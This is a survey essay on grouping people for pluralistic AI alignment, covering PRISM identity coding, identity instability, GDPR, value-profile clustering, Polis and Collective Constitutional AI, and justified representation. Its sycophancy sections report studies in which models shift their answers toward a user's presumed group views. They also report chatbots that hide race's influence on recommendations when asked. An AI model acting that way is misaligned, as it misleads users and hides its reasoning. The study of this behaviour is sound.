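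A developer could therefore use a ranking to choose which of a person's labels to use, but the ranking doesn't show which label predicts that person's opinions. Party came last here, yet it is the best predictor of Americans' views on abortion or gun laws. The question was also about what matters "in general", whereas Sen's vegetarian linguist would answer differently at dinner and at a lecture.

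### From 264 descriptions to nine categories

PRISM is the best-known alignment dataset to let people describe their identity in free text. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with 21 language models and rated the replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no preset list would have suited people from so many places. Few projects since have asked about identity as carefully.

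Participants gave 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion, far too many for most statistical analysis. Kirk and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo sort the descriptions into categories, but it made mistakes, such as classifying people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the answers independently, agreeing on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases, and discussed the rest. For ethnicity, they could often consult a simpler answer the participant had given earlier to Prolific, the recruitment company. They ended up with nine categories for ethnicity and twelve for religion, counting "Prefer not to say".

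High agreement between two coders means that they share conventions, but participants might still reject the categories they were assigned. An easy way to check would be to show people their category and let them correct it.

The coding lost some of what people said about themselves. If a person wrote something ambiguous, such as "american", and Prolific had no record of their ethnicity, the coders put them under "Prefer not to say". This is more cautious than guessing, but it discards the person's answer. The 86 people in that category may include some who refused to answer and some whose answers didn't fit, and the category doesn't distinguish them. "Black / African" would cover both a Zulu speaker in Durban and a Black Londoner. The coders also generally counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, so an atheist who wrote "culturally Jewish" would be counted as Jewish. That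 makes sense for questions about holidays, but much less for questions about God.

For gender, Kirk and colleagues used a closed list with a box for other descriptions. Only three people filled in the box. One complained about "wokery" and said that there were two genders and he was male, so the coders recorded him as male. When a description was less clear, they chose "Prefer not to say" to avoid overriding the participant.

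Kirk and colleagues published people's original descriptions of their ethnicity and religion alongside the categories, so anyone who dislikes the coding can redo it. But the smallest groups have too few people for precise estimates. PRISM has 31 Muslims and five Hindus. If half of all Muslims and half of all Hindus prefer a certain reply, estimates from samples of these sizes have standard errors of 9 and 22 percentage points. A developer has to merge such groups or leave them out, so free text only postpones the choice of a list. However, coders who choose the list later can see which answers it fails to fit.

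### Whose word should count

One reason to accept people's own answers is that they know more about themselves than others do. No one could tell from the nurse's passports or surname that the nurse identifies as Kurdish. But people can be wrong about their ancestry, so knowledge alone can't justify giving them the final word.

Talia Mae Bettcher offers a different justification in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009). Bettcher argues that when people say who they are, others owe them a kind of deference, even though people can be wrong about themselves. Overruling them takes over something that is theirs to say. This explains why misclassifying someone can wrong them even if it has no further consequences. A model that addresses the nurse as a Turk makes a factual mistake of a sort, but the nurse might well hear it as an insult, because Turkey restricted the public use of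 Kurdish for years.

The argument is more convincing for some identities than for others. In 2018 the American senator Elizabeth Warren published a DNA test to support family stories of Native American ancestry. The Cherokee Nation objected that a DNA test can't establish tribal citizenship, which the nation itself determines. Warren later apologised. Existing members have a claim to decide who belongs in this case, so a developer who wants a panel of Cherokee citizens should use the nation's records. Self-identification would be the right rule for studying the much larger group of people who feel Cherokee.

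The details people choose to mention about themselves are also informative. If the nurse mentions being a nurse and a parent but not their ethnicity, that is a reason not to treat them mainly as a Kurd. PRISM let participants do something like this by asking them to describe their values and anything else important to them. Participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy.

It is harder to know what to conclude when someone doesn't mention a group. Smith discusses the theory that people mention what sets them apart, so members of a majority tend to leave out what they share with most others. A white American who never mentions race may still have opinions that race has influenced. Other people keep quiet out of caution. Bisexual Americans, for instance, are less likely than gay men and lesbians to disclose their orientation to family or at work, so the same people would describe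 themselves differently in an anonymous survey than to an employer's chatbot.

### Where self-identification misleads

Two people can also choose the same label and mean different things by it. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, though the census also includes Chinese people in that category. In the United States, people more often use it for East Asians. A developer who pools the two countries' "Asian" raters is averaging the answers of people who were not identifying with the same group.

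Self-identification causes a more serious problem when the developer wants to protect people from harm. Health researchers use the term "men who have sex with men" because many such men don't call themselves gay or bisexual, and a virus spreads regardless of the label. If a company tests its chatbot's sexual health advice only with men who identify as gay, it won't learn how the advice works for the others. The people whom others treat as members of a group may differ from those who identify as members, as with Haslanger's and Jenkins's definitions of gender.

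A developer who wants to study discrimination might therefore record how others see a person. *Diversity-in-a-dish* (2026), a paper on choosing donors for stem-cell research, describes how doctors and office staff classify people by appearance, name or accent. These judgements aren't stable either. In a large American study that began in 1979, the race that interviewers recorded changed at least once for about one participant in five.

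The third difficulty arises when a label brings influence. If a developer has 1,000 raters, 100 of them from a minority, and gives the minority half of the total weight, each minority member counts nine times as much as any other rater. Anyone who cares about the outcome then has a reason to claim membership. Brazil's federal universities faced this problem with the places they reserve for Black and mixed-race students. At first, applicants only had to declare their race. After complaints about false declarations, many universities set up committees that look at the applicants and can reject their declarations. This deters fraud, but it brings back ascription and all its faults. Milder measures are probably enough for a developer, such as recording the labels before anyone knows how they will be used and paying every rater the same.

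### How often people change their answers

Even honest answers about race and ethnicity can change over time. Researchers linked the 2000 and 2010 US census records of 162 million people and found that the recorded race or Hispanic origin of about 9.8 million of them, or 6.1%, had changed, as *Diversity-in-a-dish* also reports. Only about 3% of people recorded as white and not Hispanic changed their answers, compared with 6% of those recorded as Black and 9% of those recorded as Asian. American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of several races changed theirs much more often.

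A developer can rely least on a single answer from people in those last groups. According to *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, only 40% of people who reported several races in the 2000 US census did so again in a follow-up survey. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* notes that about 10% of the Australians who identified as Indigenous in 2006 had switched to a non-Indigenous category or skipped the question by 2011. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (2026) reports that 23% of people in each of the UK census's "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched categories between 1991 and 2001.

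Some of these changes have causes other than people rethinking who they are. The 2001 census in England and Wales offered "Mixed" categories that the 1991 form had lacked, so some people changed category because a better option had appeared. One person also often fills in the form for a whole household, and a father and daughter may describe the same grandmother differently.

Some of the movement between groups follows people's circumstances. *The stability of ethnic identity* cites research in which children of immigrants more often called themselves White British if their parents had a higher social position, but those who had done well themselves were more likely to claim a minority identity. Such choices were mostly open to people of European origin, presumably because others would accept them.

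### Identities that follow politics

The most awkward possibility for alignment is that people choose identities to suit their opinions. Political scientists usually treat ethnicity, religion and sexuality as causes of political views. Egan (2020) tested the reverse in *Identity as Dependent Variable*, using repeated surveys of the same Americans over four years. Small but significant shares changed how they described their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or class, generally toward identities typical of the party and ideology they had reported earlier.

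Race seems to follow the same pattern. In the Niskanen Center's *How our politics changes our racial views and identities*, Alexander Agadjanian reports that 8% of people changed their racial identification between 2016 and 2020. Agadjanian and Lacy (2021), in *Changing Votes, Changing Identities?*, found that voting Republican in 2016 after not doing so in 2012 was strongly associated with changing from a nonwhite to a white identity. This association can't establish which change came first. Egan's design is better here because he measured politics before identity changed.

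In an experiment by the Survey Center on American Life (2023), however, prompting people to think about LGBTQ politics before asking about their identity had no detectable effect on how many of the 5,000 respondents identified as LGBTQ. One possible explanation, the Center suggests, is that the effect was too small to find. If half of the respondents saw the prompt and a tenth of each half identified as LGBTQ, a difference of less than about 1.7 percentage points would have been hard to detect. A reminder in a questionnaire is also a weak substitute for years of living among people with the same politics, so the result is compatible with Egan's.

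If values influence identity, sorting people by identity partly sorts them by values. A population might include 200 people who are attracted to their own sex, half of them liberal and half conservative. If 80 of the liberals and 40 of the conservatives call themselves gay or bisexual, the self-identified group is 67% liberal, although only half of the people with that attraction are. A researcher could easily conclude that being gay makes people liberal, even though nobody's politics changed. In an earlier article, *Group Cohesion without Group Mobilization*, Egan calls this mechanism selection and argues that it may explain much of the political unity among lesbians, gays and bisexuals. The usual explanation is that members influence one another after they join.

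For prediction, the circularity is harmless and even helpful, as it is with political party. It does harm when a developer wants to represent or protect everyone in a certain position, because the 60 conservatives who avoid the label are left out, and the remaining group looks more united than the people it is supposed to represent. A developer could compare the identities people stated some years ago with the values they express now. This would remove the effect of label changes made since the first survey, but not of choices people made before it.

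The evidence so far suggests that the problem is modest for race in the United States, where most people give the same answer each time they are asked. It is probably larger for religion, because people can leave a religion when they stop agreeing with it.

### When a user tells a model who they are

People also identify themselves in conversation, and this affects how models respond. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave users racially stereotypical recommendations whether the users had stated their race or revealed it indirectly. When users asked about this, the replies obscured the influence of race.

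Users sometimes want a different answer because of the group they belong to. A person who says they are Muslim and asks for a dinner recipe will probably want one without pork. Adapting the answer becomes a problem when the question is about opinions, because the model may tell people what it expects members of their group to think. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or presumed views.

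Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models for their opinions on 450 invented news items about US policy, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts included no information about the user, while others added a profile of one of nine American political types, an opinion in the user's own voice, or both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, then scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

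When given only a profile, all 13 models shifted toward the opinion it suggested. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Models that reacted strongly to a profile tended to react weakly to a stated opinion (a correlation of −0.76), so a test that uses only stated opinions would miss the problem in some of the most affected models.

The most telling result comes from prompts where the user's profile conflicted with their stated opinion. When a user with the profile "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right, toward the group's views and away from the user's. The exact figures are uncertain because the scoring models agreed less with one another on these prompts, but the shift is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

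Users may also not notice the lean, because replies to a profile favored one side while often looking balanced. The scoring models flagged 18% of replies as treating one side as the only defensible one when the prompt said nothing about the user, 30% when it included a profile, and 38% when it included a stated opinion.

These political profiles, however, described the group's politics as well as its demographics, so the models had to infer much less than they would if a user wrote "I'm Kurdish". We can't tell from the experiment how they would respond to that.

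In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues examined what happens when developers deliberately align a model to a group. They sorted OpinionQA's respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. For each question, they generated chat replies that argued for each group's most common answer and replies that argued for other answers. They then aligned four small open models to each group in three ways, for 156 combinations. The first method put a one-line description of the user in the prompt. The second trained the model on the replies that matched the group's answer, and the third, direct preference optimization, also trained it to avoid the other replies.

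On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the models chose the following:

| Method | Own group's most common answer | Another group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Description in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on matching replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimization | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Zhao and colleagues found that telling a model who the user was hardly brought its answers closer to the real answers of the user's group. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, but they measured whether a model leans in the expected direction. A model's answers can shift far toward its representation of a conservative without matching the answers conservatives give most often, much as demographic prompts can push ratings toward a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues also gave the model only one line about the user, while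 Fu and colleagues gave it a whole profile.

Zhao and colleagues then tested for side effects with seven measures of sycophancy. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers when a user hinted at a wrong one or objected "Are you sure?". They also had the models reply to 200 Reddit posts by people who had described a quarrel and been judged in the wrong by other users. The test prompts identified the user's group only when the method itself added a description.

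After direct preference optimization, models aligned to Republicans affirmed the people who wrote the posts less than before, and three of the four models aligned to Democrats affirmed them more. The two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The Democrat-aligned models also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged, and on average they accepted the writers' accounts of events less readily. Because the measures moved in opposite directions, a single sycophancy score would have hidden much of the change.

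Some of this is probably not sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned one side's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it isn't sycophantic. They also trained each version only once, and all four models are small. But the experiment does show that training a model on a group's survey answers can change how it behaves in conversations unrelated to the survey.

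The study also shows how detail can be lost when researchers sort people's own descriptions into groups. To get enough respondents for each question, Zhao and colleagues left out people who leaned toward neither party and merged the widowed with the divorced. As a result, no version of the model represents people who lean toward neither party, and a widow gets the most common answer from a group that may include few other widows.

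A sensible policy for a chatbot would be to use a stated identity when it is relevant to the request, as with the recipe, and to ask people for their opinions instead of guessing. Kantharuban and colleagues add that a chatbot should disclose when a user's identity influenced its recommendations. That would at least give the user a chance to object.

### What European law allows

European Union law restricts how developers may find out who belongs to which group. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs or political opinions, or that concern a person's health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Article 9 does not cover age, gender or nationality. The most useful exception for a developer is explicit consent, which people must give for a specific purpose and can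 later withdraw. Another exception covers research and statistics, if EU or national law provides for it and sets safeguards.

The rule also applies when a developer guesses someone's group. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that a partner's name is sensitive data if readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. A developer who infers ethnicity from surnames, or religion from users' questions, therefore needs the same kind of justification as one who asks people directly, and is less likely to have their consent. In 2024 the court added that a man who had spoken publicly about being gay had not allowed Facebook to use other data about his orientation for advertising. By the same reasoning, a user who mentions her religion to a chatbot has probably not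 agreed to let the company use it to assign her to a group.

European law thus favours self-identification over inference. Kirk and colleagues used self-identification in PRISM. Participants gave informed consent, could decline any demographic question, and can ask to have their data removed. But a dataset that depends on consent includes only the people who give it. Suppose 100 gay users are evenly split on a proposed rule for how a model should behave. If 35 supporters and 15 opponents agree to record their orientation, the data will show 70% support among gay users.

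The GDPR's restrictions also cover political opinions and philosophical beliefs, so developers can't avoid the restrictions by recording opinions instead of identities. The GDPR doesn't cover statistics that can't be used to identify anyone, so published group averages are the easiest data to use legally, though they hide disagreement within each group.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a further exception. As adopted, it lets developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to other AI systems. The exception would help an auditor check whether a filter wrongly removes more posts by Black users, but a developer who wants to collect people's religion to train a model on what believers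 value would still need their consent or some other exception.

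## Grouping people by how they judge

The grouping rules so far all start from a label supplied by a state, a pollster or the person. A developer can instead group people who make similar judgements. In the invented city, a retired bus driver and a student who answer every question about streets the same way would belong to one group, though they share no demographic category. This method selects for agreement directly instead of relying on a shared label to produce it. The group should therefore predict its members' judgements better than a demographic group would, provided that they also agree on questions they haven't been asked yet.

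### From ratings to a profile

The developer first needs a way to compare people who may have rated different things. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use value profiles for this. Their method has four steps:

1. They divide each person's ratings at random into two parts.
2. A language model reads the first part and writes a profile of the values that could explain it. For someone who rated chatbot conversations for toxicity, the profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language.
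3. A second model reads the profile and gives a probability for each rating the person could have given to the items in the second part.
4. They train this second model on half of the people and test it on the other half, so it can't succeed by memorising individuals.

They then repeat the training with other information in place of the profile: the person's demographic labels, the past ratings themselves, or nothing at all. To compare these, they measure how much each one reduces the model's loss on new ratings:

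usable information = (loss with no information) − (loss with the information)

The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. Suppose a model with no information about people always gives their actual ratings a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. When the model is given their past ratings, the probability rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.74 bits. When it is given their profiles instead, the probability is 0.57 and the loss is 0.81 bits. The past ratings then contain 0.26 bits of usable information and the profiles contain 0.19, so the profiles keep about 72% of the usable information in the past ratings.

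On the four largest of their six datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the past ratings. Demographic labels generally added little, and the gain was not statistically significant. OpinionQA, a political opinion survey, was the exception. Party and ideology were highly predictive there, and demographics did at least as well as profiles. The best predictions usually came from combining profiles and demographics.

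As the example shows, a profile can keep 72% of the information in past ratings and still improve the predictions only modestly, because those ratings may not contain much information to begin with. One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, has no human raters in the usual sense. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a rater, which presumably makes these raters unusually easy to describe briefly.

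A profile is also only a model's guess at why someone judged as they did, and several different values could explain the same ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) infers profiles from what people write instead of how they rate, and it found that models often disagree about the values in a text. When several models scored how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value, their scores had opposite signs 48% of the time. Having the models rank texts against one another reduced this to 29%. Profiles are in plain language, so people can at least read theirs and object if it is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also letting people edit their profiles.

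### From profiles to clusters

To form groups, Sorensen and colleagues pick 100 profiles at random as candidates. The second model predicts how a person with each profile would rate every item. A search procedure then looks for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best explains everyone's ratings when each person is assigned the best-fitting one. People assigned the same profile form a cluster.

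A new person joins the cluster whose profile makes their ratings most probable. Suppose someone has called two comments acceptable and a third toxic. Under a "tolerant" profile, the model gives those three ratings probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and under a "sensitive" profile 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.29 and 0.14, so the person joins the tolerant cluster. They need not have rated any of the same comments as the other members, whereas most earlier clustering methods required some overlap.

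Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information on DICES, a dataset of toxicity ratings for chatbot conversations, and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight clusters, predictions on both datasets were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. On the other two large datasets, which cover hate speech and moral judgements, clusters kept at least 20% but much less than individual profiles did. Either the method missed the right clusters there, or people's disagreements don't fall into a few types.

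The clusters also beat the best single demographic category on all three large datasets that record demographics, with the same number of groups or fewer. This comparison somewhat favours clusters, because the developer needs a person's ratings to assign them to a cluster, while a new user who has rated nothing can still state their religion or country.

The clusters reflected different traits in each dataset. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the method wasn't given anyone's political leaning. These clusters mostly matched a label that people already use. On DICES, the two clusters differed in how sensitive people were to toxicity, and when Sorensen and colleagues made four clusters, every demographic category was spread almost evenly across them. DICES is the better case for latent groups, since grouping people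 by demographics would not have produced these clusters. But it has only 160 raters, so each test covered about 80 new people.

### When a person's answers are missing

*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) seems to go further and make demographics unnecessary. The researchers gave 14 copies of a language model the World Values Survey answers of 480 people in 12 countries. They told each copy to act as a sociologist with one specialty and summarise each person's answers. Thirteen specialties covered areas such as religion, migration and economic values, and the other covered demographics. Another model then used the combined summaries to fill in the survey again as each person. An answer counted as correct if it leaned the same way as the person's own. Accuracy was 90.78% with the demographic summary and 90.54% without it.

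That small drop is weak evidence against demographics, because the model was answering the questions that the profile summarised. If a profile describes someone as devout, a model can guess how they answered a question about God without knowing their age or income. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed one area of values from the profile and had the model infer it from the rest. Accuracy fell to 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without. A simpler method, which lists a person's answers as statements, scored 52.1%, so the 2.6 points lost without demographics are about half of the profile method's lead.

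Demographics therefore matter little when a developer knows what someone thinks about a subject, and somewhat more when the developer has to guess. The rest of the profile also helped more in some countries than in others. The lead over the simpler method was 13.7 points in Britain but only 0.1 in Egypt and 1.0 in Kenya, so results from one country may be a poor guide to another.

### Opinion groups in Polis

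Political consultations grouped people by opinion before alignment researchers did. Polis is an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and can add statements for others to vote on. Taiwan's government used it when deciding how to regulate Uber, and the German political movement Aufstehen used it for a conversation with 33,547 participants.

The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything. As *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes, Polis processes the matrix in three steps. First, it fills in the missing votes with estimates. Then it reduces the columns to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point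 on a map. Finally, it clusters the points.

The clustering method is k-means. It places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Polis tries two to five clusters and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

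In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to write principles for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they could not use in training, which left 275 statements. The average participant had voted on fewer than 40 statements.

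Polis's method produced two opinion groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than the reported 1,002 participants.) Huang and colleagues then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus, the product of its support in every group g:

GAC(s) = P(agree | g₁, s) × P(agree | g₂, s) × …

This score is the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support one statement, and 76% of each group supports another. Both statements have about 76% support overall, but the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.58, because a majority in one group can't make up for opposition in the other.

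The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the principles Anthropic was already using. This put the cutoff at 0.723. To reach it, a statement needed about 85% support in each group if both supported it equally, or about 72% in one group if everyone in the other supported it.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped, though the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. But its answers to OpinionQA's questions matched Americans' opinions less well across the political spectrum, by 2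 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, as principles about impartiality would lead it to do. People's own opinions can differ from what they want from a chatbot, so a model can't always match both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose apply to everyone. Group-aware consensus answers this objection only for minorities that form a cluster. Suppose 100 members of the larger group reject a statement and all the other participants accept it. These 100 are an internal minority of a group they never chose to join. Support in their group is 608/708, or 86%, so the statement scores 0.86 and easily passes.

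The rule also lets a minority block principles but not add them. If the smaller group wanted a principle that the larger one disliked, the constitution did not include it.

### Representation without clusters

Voting theorists can protect minorities without first deciding who they are, using a criterion called justified representation. Haris Aziz and colleagues defined it in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2017) for elections in which n voters each approve as many candidates as they like and k candidates win. It requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner.

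Suppose that 100 people choose five principles for a chatbot, so a set needs 100/5 = 20 people:

| People | Principles they approve |
|---|---|
| 60 | Five about frankness |
| 25 | Three about kindness |
| 15 | One about respect for religion |

If the five principles with the most approvals win, all five are about frankness. This violates justified representation, because the 25 people who agree on kindness are more than the 20 needed for a claim, yet they approve none of the winners. Replacing one frankness principle with one about kindness fixes this. The 15 people are too few to have a claim when there are five places, but they would have one if there were ten, because a group would then need only ten people.

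A simple procedure always works without checking every possible set. It chooses the principle with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain. In the example, it picks a principle about frankness, then one about kindness, then the one about religion. Any principles can fill the last two places.

People don't need to share a label to be grouped this way, so the 25 might be nurses, Quakers and teenagers who don't know one another. The sets can also overlap. Someone who approves principles about both frankness and kindness counts toward both sets, whereas k-means would put them in only one cluster.

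However, this guarantee is weak, because it would still hold if the 60 people who want frankness got only one of the five principles. A stronger version, extended justified representation, guarantees more to larger sets of people. Since 60 is three times 20 and the 60 agree on at least three principles, at least one of them must approve three of the winners. In this example, that means all of them do.

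Justified representation and group-aware consensus produce very different constitutions. If the groups of 60, 25 and 15 in the example were three clusters, every principle would score zero on group-aware consensus, because at least one cluster rejects it entirely. Group-aware consensus selects principles that nearly everyone can accept, while justified representation gives each large enough set of people something they want. Justified representation suits a list of views that a model should be able to present. It is riskier for rules that a model must follow all at once, because rules such as frankness and kindness can conflict, and Huang and colleagues already left such conflicts for their model to resolve. Sparse votes are another obstacle, because when people have voted on only a seventh of the statements, a developer often can't tell whether 20 of them agree.

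Some evidence suggests that people notice the difference between methods. In a randomised trial by Venkat in 2024, participants felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm, which comes from the same branch of voting theory, than by one from Polis. Gelauff (2026) cites this trial in *It Takes Three to Converse* but knows of few others that compare such tools.

### Communities that people join

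Members of a latent group have usually never met, but people who judge alike also seek one another out, for example in online communities. These have written rules, moderators who enforce them and regulars who know what other members like. In *ComPO* (2025), Kumar, Park and colleagues used Reddit's communities as the groups. They collected questions and answers along with users' votes, and trained the model with the name of the community each vote came from. This made its answers fit the communities' preferences better. Performance fell when they replaced the community names with random ones, which suggests that the model had learned something about particular communities.

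Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a community as a demographic subgroup, since a community may reflect shared practices or self-selection. The same person can ask for blunt criticism in a writers' forum and gentle encouragement in a forum for new parents. A model that follows each community's norms could be right to answer that person differently in the two forums.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, make this a general principle. They expect moral disagreement to last, so they want AI systems to behave appropriately in each setting and communities to be able to customise them. They think conventions and institutions for managing conflict, such as courts and negotiation, hold a diverse society together and can work without shared values.

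One advantage of communities over clusters is that moderators can speak for them, and members can argue with the moderators or leave. But a community's norms may not be its members' values. Leibo and colleagues point out that people often follow rules they disagree with, out of self-interest, habit or fear of punishment. Votes on Reddit are also biased toward the views of people who stayed and bothered to vote.

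Communities' norms also affect outsiders. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex couple's wedding. A developer who customises a model for the baker's community still has to decide how the model should respond when the couple writes to the bakery, and neither side's norms can settle that.

### Groups of one

If smaller groups describe their members better, a developer could keep dividing until each group has one member. Young saw this as a defeat for demographic categories, but a model that can use a value profile makes groups of one practical. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, November 2026) takes this profile from a 57-item questionnaire that scores how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as achievement or tradition, relative to that person's own average.

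For each request, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value. Suppose someone scores +1.2 on achievement, +0.5 on caring for others and −0.8 on tradition. They ask whether to take a job far from a sick parent. If the relevance of the three values is 1, 1 and 0.5, the products are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4. The model then gives advice that favours achievement and care, and puts less weight on tradition.

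Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on 152 Americans' profiles, chosen to be as different as possible, and compared each person's ranking of the relevant values with the ranking expressed in the model's advice. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order:

| Information or method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Demographics | 0.133 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 |
| Only the relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 |
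| Relevant values plus training for each value | 0.522 |

Knowing someone's age, gender, ethnicity and party made almost no difference. Supplying only the relevant values helped more than supplying all 19. These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but the first four rows had the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Another language model judged which values the advice expressed, so the correlations depend on that model's judgment. The effect was smaller when people did the judging. In a separate study of the version that puts only the relevant values in the prompt, they rated the targeted values 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 in ordinary advice. No one tested whether people preferred advice that fitted their profile, and someone who cares a lot about achievement may go to a chatbot to hear a different view.

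The improvement was also uneven. Even with the strongest method, advice fit people less well if they cared most about power, status or wealth than if they cared most about other people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults cause this. They add that advice fitted to a person's values is probably more persuasive, so someone could use a profile of those values to manipulate that person. They say systems should use such a profile only with consent the person can withdraw.

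If each person is treated as a separate group, no group contains disagreement or a minority. But this approach can't be used to decide anything that has to be the same for everyone, such as whether a model explains how to pick a lock. Wu and Bodhwani also note that predicting individuals well doesn't show that a model covers the range of views in a population. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) uses clusters to find the main types of disagreement and a separate system to predict individuals.

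### Whether the clusters are real

K-means returns as many clusters as the user specifies, even when the data contain none. Suppose people's views on car-free streets are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. With two clusters, the method splits them at 50. It puts people at 49 and 51 in different groups, though they nearly agree, and people at 1 and 49 in the same group. Polis always reports between two and five groups, so it can never show that the public is a single group with a range of views, or that it has nine groups.

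The number of groups also affects the consensus score, even when people's opinions stay the same. If 85% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

Clusters also depend on which questions people answer. The same people could fall into political camps on OpinionQA and into tolerant and sensitive groups on DICES. This fits Sen's view that different affiliations matter in different settings, but it means a developer can't cluster people once and reuse the groups for everything. In Polis, the organiser writes the first statements and decides which later ones to admit, and so influences which disagreements can appear.

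Gelauff examined the records of 119 Polis conversations and found that the clusters in the exported data can't be reproduced from the votes. Polis updates its groups while people are still voting, and each update starts from the result of the last one, so the same votes in a different order could produce different groups. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once a conversation has closed. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* also questions the choice of clustering method, and suggests one that aims to represent people's attitudes fairly instead of only minimising distances on a map.

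Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that clusters stay stable when the sample changes, predict answers to new questions, and add something beyond simple labels or a few earlier answers. A developer could do part of this by splitting the questions in half and clustering people separately on each half. If each half produces two equal clusters and the two groupings are unrelated, two people who share a cluster in one grouping will share a cluster in the other only half the time. Useful clusters should keep people together much more often than that. Sorensen and colleagues' clusters pass one important test, since they predict ratings by people whose data played no part in forming them. No one yet knows whether a different set of questions on the same subject would produce the same clusters. Clusters can also drift as members change their minds.

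### Groups that the law does not recognise

Even a stable cluster has no spokesperson, and its members may not know it exists. People who share the "sensitive" profile can't complain as a group that a chatbot treats them badly if nobody has told them that they belong to one. Polis reduces this problem by showing participants the opinion groups.

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines what this means for discrimination law in Europe and North America. The law protects groups such as women or ethnic minorities because their members usually can't change the trait that defines the group or shouldn't have to, the trait is usually irrelevant to the decision, and the group has suffered a history of disadvantage. Most legal scholars also require a group to be socially salient, meaning that people recognise it and treat its members differently in many parts of life. Being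 refused a job because of bushy eyebrows is unfair, but people with bushy eyebrows aren't also treated differently at school and in the housing market, as people can be because of their race.

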